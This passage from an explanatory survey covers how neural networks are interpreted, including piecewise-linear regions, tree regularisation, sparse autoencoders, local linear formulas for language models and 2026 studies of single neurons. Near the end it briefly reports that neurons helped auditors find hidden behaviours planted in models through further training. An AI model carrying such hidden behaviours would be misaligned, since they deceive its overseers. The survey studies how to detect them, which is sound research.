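Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, use this relationship to create more pieces near the data. Early in training, they penalize large weighted sums, which draws borders towards the training cases. They then phase the penalty out. They prove that, under mild conditions, each additional border that cuts through the neighbourhood of a case adds at least one piece there. The penalty increased the number of pieces in small networks with two features, where they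 could count every piece. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it made networks more accurate early in training and left their final accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

The method is meant to improve accuracy, but it makes the pieces around each case smaller, and a reader needs larger ones. A penalty for small weighted sums might push borders away from the data, but Wei and colleagues did not test this. In the OpenBox experiments, constraining the weights did reduce the number of occupied pieces.

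### Networks that resemble a small tree

Tree regularisation trains a network to make decisions that a small tree can imitate. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, minimise

prediction error + λ × size of the imitating tree,

where the size reflects how many steps a person needs to follow the tree, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. Ordinary training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, but a tree's size changes in jumps. The researchers therefore replace the size with a smooth estimate.

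They applied the method to speech recognition and to treatment data for patients with sepsis or HIV. They report that their networks were noticeably more accurate than trees trained on their own. At low complexity, their networks were also more accurate than networks with the usual penalties on large weights. Many of their networks were recurrent networks, which process a series of measurements over time and are not piecewise linear.

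A single small tree may be too crude for all of a hospital's patients. In a regional version, experts divide the patients into familiar groups, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive care, and the penalty favours a small tree for each group. In both versions the network still makes the decisions and the tree only approximates them, so a doctor who follows the tree will sometimes get a different answer from the network's.

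### What a shallow network can copy from a tree

Kumar's finding that trees are infinitely complex for networks with one hidden layer helps explain what this kind of imitation can achieve. Complexity here is roughly the smallest total weight that such a network needs to produce a function, however many units it has. With one feature, it depends mainly on the total change in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has a slope of 100, so the slope changes by 100 at each end, or 200 in total. Over a width of 0.001 the total is 2,000, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a tree's sudden jump.

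Ramps don't help when there are two or more features. Intuitively, this is because each unit's border runs straight across the whole input space, while the edges of a box stop at its corners. Blurring the box in all directions makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

Copying only the tree's decisions is much easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 exactly inside the box and stays below 1 everywhere else. A network that approves applicants scoring at least 1 then makes the same decisions as the tree, and its complexity is finite. The score can also come close to the tree's output of 1 inside the box and 0 outside, but this requires greater complexity.

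Perfect agreement on decisions is therefore weak evidence that a network reaches them the way a tree does. The network's scores may rise gradually where the tree has a threshold, so its local linear models may emphasize different features from the ones the tree tests. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer. With a second layer, a single unit can combine two ramps r₁ and r₂ as max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1), which is 1 where both ramps are 1 and 0 where either is 0. A tree, in turn, needs many small steps to approximate a slope, as the x² example showed.

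### Trees that don't share features

Boosted ensembles are hard to audit partly because the same feature appears in many trees with different thresholds. Krishnamoorthy proposes an ensemble in which each original feature belongs to at most one tree. The lender's two trees would break this rule because both split on income and debt. Under the rule, any joint effect of income and debt has to be in one tree, where an auditor can see all of it.

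The method has three stages:

1. Build a limited list of candidate features, which includes the original ones, simple conditions on one or two of them, and combinations such as products.
2. Grow small trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Once a tree uses a feature, no later tree may use it.
3. Discard the values in the leaves and fit new ones for all the trees together, using a penalty that sets many of them to zero.

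Krishnamoorthy tested the method on 12 small medical and biological datasets and counted the conditions an auditor would have to read. The comparison includes RuleFit, which selects and weights rules from an ensemble, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with step curves and some interactions between pairs of features. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | AUC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
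|---|---|---|---|
| Trees that don't share features | 0.830 | 72 | 30 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 78 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 29 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 279 |

An auditor could read 72 conditions in an afternoon. The figure for EBM overstates how hard it is to read, though, because it includes every small interval on a chart as a separate item. A person can take in a curve with 100 steps at a glance, and Ravina and colleagues' method could reduce it to five segments.

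The standard version also does not fully separate the features, because besides the trees it contains single terms that may reuse a feature. A strict version bans this reuse, and its average AUC was 0.813.

### When readability costs accuracy

In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, EBM, the readable model, had a higher average AUC than XGBoost. Eleven of the 12 datasets had fewer than 600 cases. With so few cases, a flexible model can mistake noise for an interaction more easily than a restricted model can. Kumar also cites recent benchmarks in which carefully tuned readable models rival black boxes in some settings.

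Interactions between features make the biggest difference to how well additive models perform. In the bicycle rental model described earlier, the effect of the hour depended on the day of the week, so no single curve for the hour can be right. In Ravina and colleagues' web search experiments, the unrestricted ensemble could learn interactions among 136 features from about two million training examples per run, and the additive models' ranking score was 9% lower.

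The loss of accuracy also depends on what the model predicts. In the FICO merging experiment, a single logistic regression was enough to separate good and bad risks. When Ravina and colleagues predicted a numerical risk score from FICO data instead, the additive models' error was 12% higher than the unrestricted ensemble's.

Small differences in a summary figure can matter too. On Krishnamoorthy's largest dataset, 11,500 recordings of brain activity, the trees that don't share features had an AUC of 0.990 in detecting seizures, compared with 0.996 for the best boosted ensemble. So when a recording with a seizure was paired with one without, the readable model ranked them in the wrong order 1% of the time, and the ensemble 0.4%. A hospital would have to decide whether being able to read the model is worth the extra errors, which it can measure first by training both models and testing them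 on the same new patients.

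## Does reading a network piece by piece work for large networks and language models?

Almost every input to a large network probably has its own piece, and most current language models have no exact pieces because their units switch on gradually. Researchers have tried to understand such models by grouping similar inputs, computing a linear map for a single prompt, and describing single units. Describing single units has given the most promising results, but the evidence comes mainly from specialists and automated tests, not from people who have to use the descriptions.

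### What changes with size

The FICO network has only 160 units, yet it used a different formula for nearly every borrower. Large language models can have more than a million units, so two different prompts would almost never share an activation pattern. An exact formula for one prompt would therefore reveal little about how the model treats similar prompts.

The inputs to these networks are also not features that people reason with. A loan officer knows what an extra thousand euros of income means, but nobody has a comparable sense of one pixel becoming slightly brighter. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number in that list usually has no meaning that people can name.

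Most language models also replace ReLU with smooth functions such as Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. Its slope changes continuously, so it can't be divided into linear pieces. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, isn't piecewise linear either. The weight of each token depends on the tokens themselves, so the model in effect multiplies parts of its input by one another, and a product such as x₁x₂ isn't linear in any region, however small.

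### Groups of neighbouring pieces

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed reading neighbouring pieces (flat-sided regions called polytopes) in groups instead of one at a time. They wanted to explain why many units respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by using a combination of units for each concept.

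Superposition works only if some units stay off. Suppose unit A responds to cat ears, clock faces and car wheels, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit, max(0, A + B − 1.5), outputs 0.5 when A and B are both 1, and 0 when only one of them is, so it detects car wheels. Someone who looked only at the sum A + B, and not at the threshold of 1.5, would miss how the network separates car wheels from the other features.

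Neighbouring pieces differ in the state of a single unit, so unless that unit has unusually large weights, their formulas are similar. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby pieces. Black and colleagues measure how near two pieces are by counting the units whose on/off states differ. They tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and on GPT-2, an early language model:

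- **Groups of nearby pieces have one meaning.** Software that saw only on/off states grouped "http" with "https" in an early layer of GPT-2, and different terms for groups of patients in medical trials in a later one. But combinations of units found by a standard method also had mostly consistent meanings, so this result doesn't show that anyone needs the pieces.
- **More borders separate images of different classes than images of the same class.** This was true after allowing for the distance between the images, and the difference grew towards the output. It was small, however, and did not appear in an untrained network.
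- **Dense borders mark where a combination of units changes its meaning.** The researchers multiplied all the activations in a layer by the same factor, which eventually changed the predicted class, for instance from cougar to cheetah. Borders were densest when they shrank the activations to about half their size. When they enlarged the activations, the class often changed where there were few borders.

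The researchers themselves judged what the groups meant. GPT-2's units are also smooth, so their on/off states depend on a chosen threshold and don't mark the borders of exact pieces. Black and colleagues write that they are "not sure" whether the approach is worth the extra complexity.

Another problem is that grouping puts each input in only one group, although a photograph can contain both a dog and a car. With 100 concepts, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and if each pair needed its own group, the grouping would do little to help a reader.

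### Shared meanings or better local formulas

Sparse autoencoders, which became the most popular alternative, allow several concepts to be active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one concept. Anthropic (2023) argued that looking at single units was not a natural way for people to understand a network, because so many units responded to unrelated inputs.

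*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that most sparse autoencoders are themselves piecewise linear. Each set of nonzero entries defines a piece. An autoencoder that always keeps the three largest of 100 entries can have 161,700 pieces, but a person needs only 100 descriptions, one per entry, to read them all. Budd and colleagues prove that a separate formula for each piece would reconstruct the activations more accurately. However, the third entry in one piece would then be unrelated to the third entry in another. Sparse autoencoders give up some accuracy so that each entry has the same meaning in every piece.

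Readable entries don't prove that the original model uses the same concepts. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on a real one. Entries can also be hard to trace. According to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a typical entry combines a huge number of units, each with its own nonlinearity, so a diagram of how the model computes it can be too large to use.

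*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model that covers the activations of two language models with between 1,000 and 32,000 regions. It describes each activation by the centre of its region plus a shift along ten directions. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers film and book genres, and its directions distinguish, for example, fantasy from television series and detective stories. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. This is some support for the idea that nearby regions have related meanings.

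About 96% of the parts in these descriptions, weighted by size, were interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The comparison used only 50 activations per method, and the tests differed. For shifts within a region, graduate students judged whether the nearest examples shared a concept that distant ones lacked. For the autoencoders, a language model checked whether an existing description matched the text.

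Shafran and colleagues also showed that moving an activation towards a region's centre can steer the model's text towards that region's theme, usually better than a sparse autoencoder does. But the regions are clusters of similar activations, not areas where the model applies one formula, so someone who knows that an activation lies in the genre region knows the topic but can't calculate the next word.

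### An exact formula for one prompt

Even without exact pieces, a computer can write a language model's output for one prompt as a linear formula. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this by running the prompt through the model and then treating some of the resulting values as constants:

1. Where the model divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread, freeze that measure.
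2. In each smooth unit, freeze the factor that makes it nonlinear.
3. In attention, freeze the weights of the tokens.

The remaining operations are all linear, so the output can be found by multiplying each token's list of numbers by that token's matrix and adding the results. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the typical error was about a millionth of the output's variation, or a thousandth with less precise arithmetic.

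In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's list has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has about 9.4 million weights. Golden interprets each matrix by extracting its few strongest patterns and finding the words closest to them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model's most likely next word was "most". The strongest patterns on the output side corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". Those on the input side corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt.

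A reader can learn from this which words the model was considering, but not what would happen if the prompt changed. For example, a single Swish unit at z = −2 outputs −0.238. Freezing the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) at 0.119 gives the formula 0.119z, which reproduces this output exactly. But a small increase in z lowers the unit's output, because Swish has a slope of −0.091 there, while the formula predicts a rise. The local linear model of a ReLU network is exact up to the nearest border, whereas Golden notes that the frozen formula is accurate only at the original input.

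Matching one output is also a weak test of an explanation. If a model outputs 6 for the input (1, 2), the formulas 6x₁, 3x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ all match. Golden's formula is informative only to the extent that freezing values doesn't hide the important parts of the calculation. The attention weights are frozen, so the formula can't explain why the model attended to "bridge".

### Describing single units

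Several studies in 2026 challenged the view that single units (neurons) are unreadable. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one understandable job. The paper gives estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

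Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons that gradually start responding to related inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron may not notice the connection.

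The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. People could count these as one theme or three. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. The researchers used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. With a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random text has nothing to do with a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable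 damage from removing the neuron. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really do have unrelated meanings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic alignment blog, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

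Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They address three objections:

| Objection | Finding |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to unrelated inputs | It contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Meanings change from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
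| Facts are spread over many neurons | They are, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts |

The 1% is not directly comparable with Cammarata's figures, because a neuron could contribute two unrelated concepts at different times but never together. Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens. According to Elie, in *J-space, open models*, the J-lens measures how the final layer responds to a small change in an earlier layer, averaged over many prompts. Because it averages local slopes, it can hide effects that go in opposite directions in different contexts.

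Readable neurons may still exchange signals that are hard to read. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the network to pack many concepts together in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. One reason Linsefors gives is that packing concepts together everywhere would cause too much interference.

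### Why the on/off state still matters

A local linear model combines the effects of all the units that are on for one input. A neuron description covers when a single unit is on and what it contributes when it is. In a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, 20 descriptions can therefore replace up to about a million local linear models. For each input, the reader still has to work out which units are on and add up their effects. In deeper networks, the reader also has to follow how earlier units turn later ones on or off.

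In many current language models, a unit's activation is Swish(g) × u, where g and u are different weighted sums and g acts as a gate. With g = 3 and u = −2, the activation is about −5.7. With g = −5 and the same u, it is only 0.07, so the gate is nearly closed. The unit multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore change the stream in opposite directions, which is why Cammarata counts them separately. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative.

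Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations can be treated as off. In the specialised parts of their Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token. The model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%. Treating most neurons as off is therefore a reasonable approximation on average, but it could still cause large errors on unusual prompts.

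### How much would a person have to read?

A small share of the neurons in a large model can still be far too many to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share fell as the models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number rose:

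| Model family | Smallest and largest model, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token, at one second each, would take about 79 hours. These figures measure the length of an explanation and do not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job. The group plans to test that claim separately.

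The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Qwen model. The result suggests that people could combine groups of similar inputs with descriptions of single neurons, since a neuron's role may be easier to describe within one group.

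Narrow questions need much shorter explanations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computations in terms of neurons is about as compact as using sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task. A person could read descriptions of 100 neurons in an afternoon, but someone would first have to choose the task and find the neurons.

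That choice limits what an auditor can discover. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions based on common text could miss what a neuron does in a rare situation, just as checking the occupied pieces can miss an empty one. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

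Neurons have already been useful for some safety tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. It is harder to predict whether a list of neuron descriptions would help a person catch an ordinary mistake. In the apartment experiments, seeing just two or eight weights made people worse at noticing that a price was wrong.
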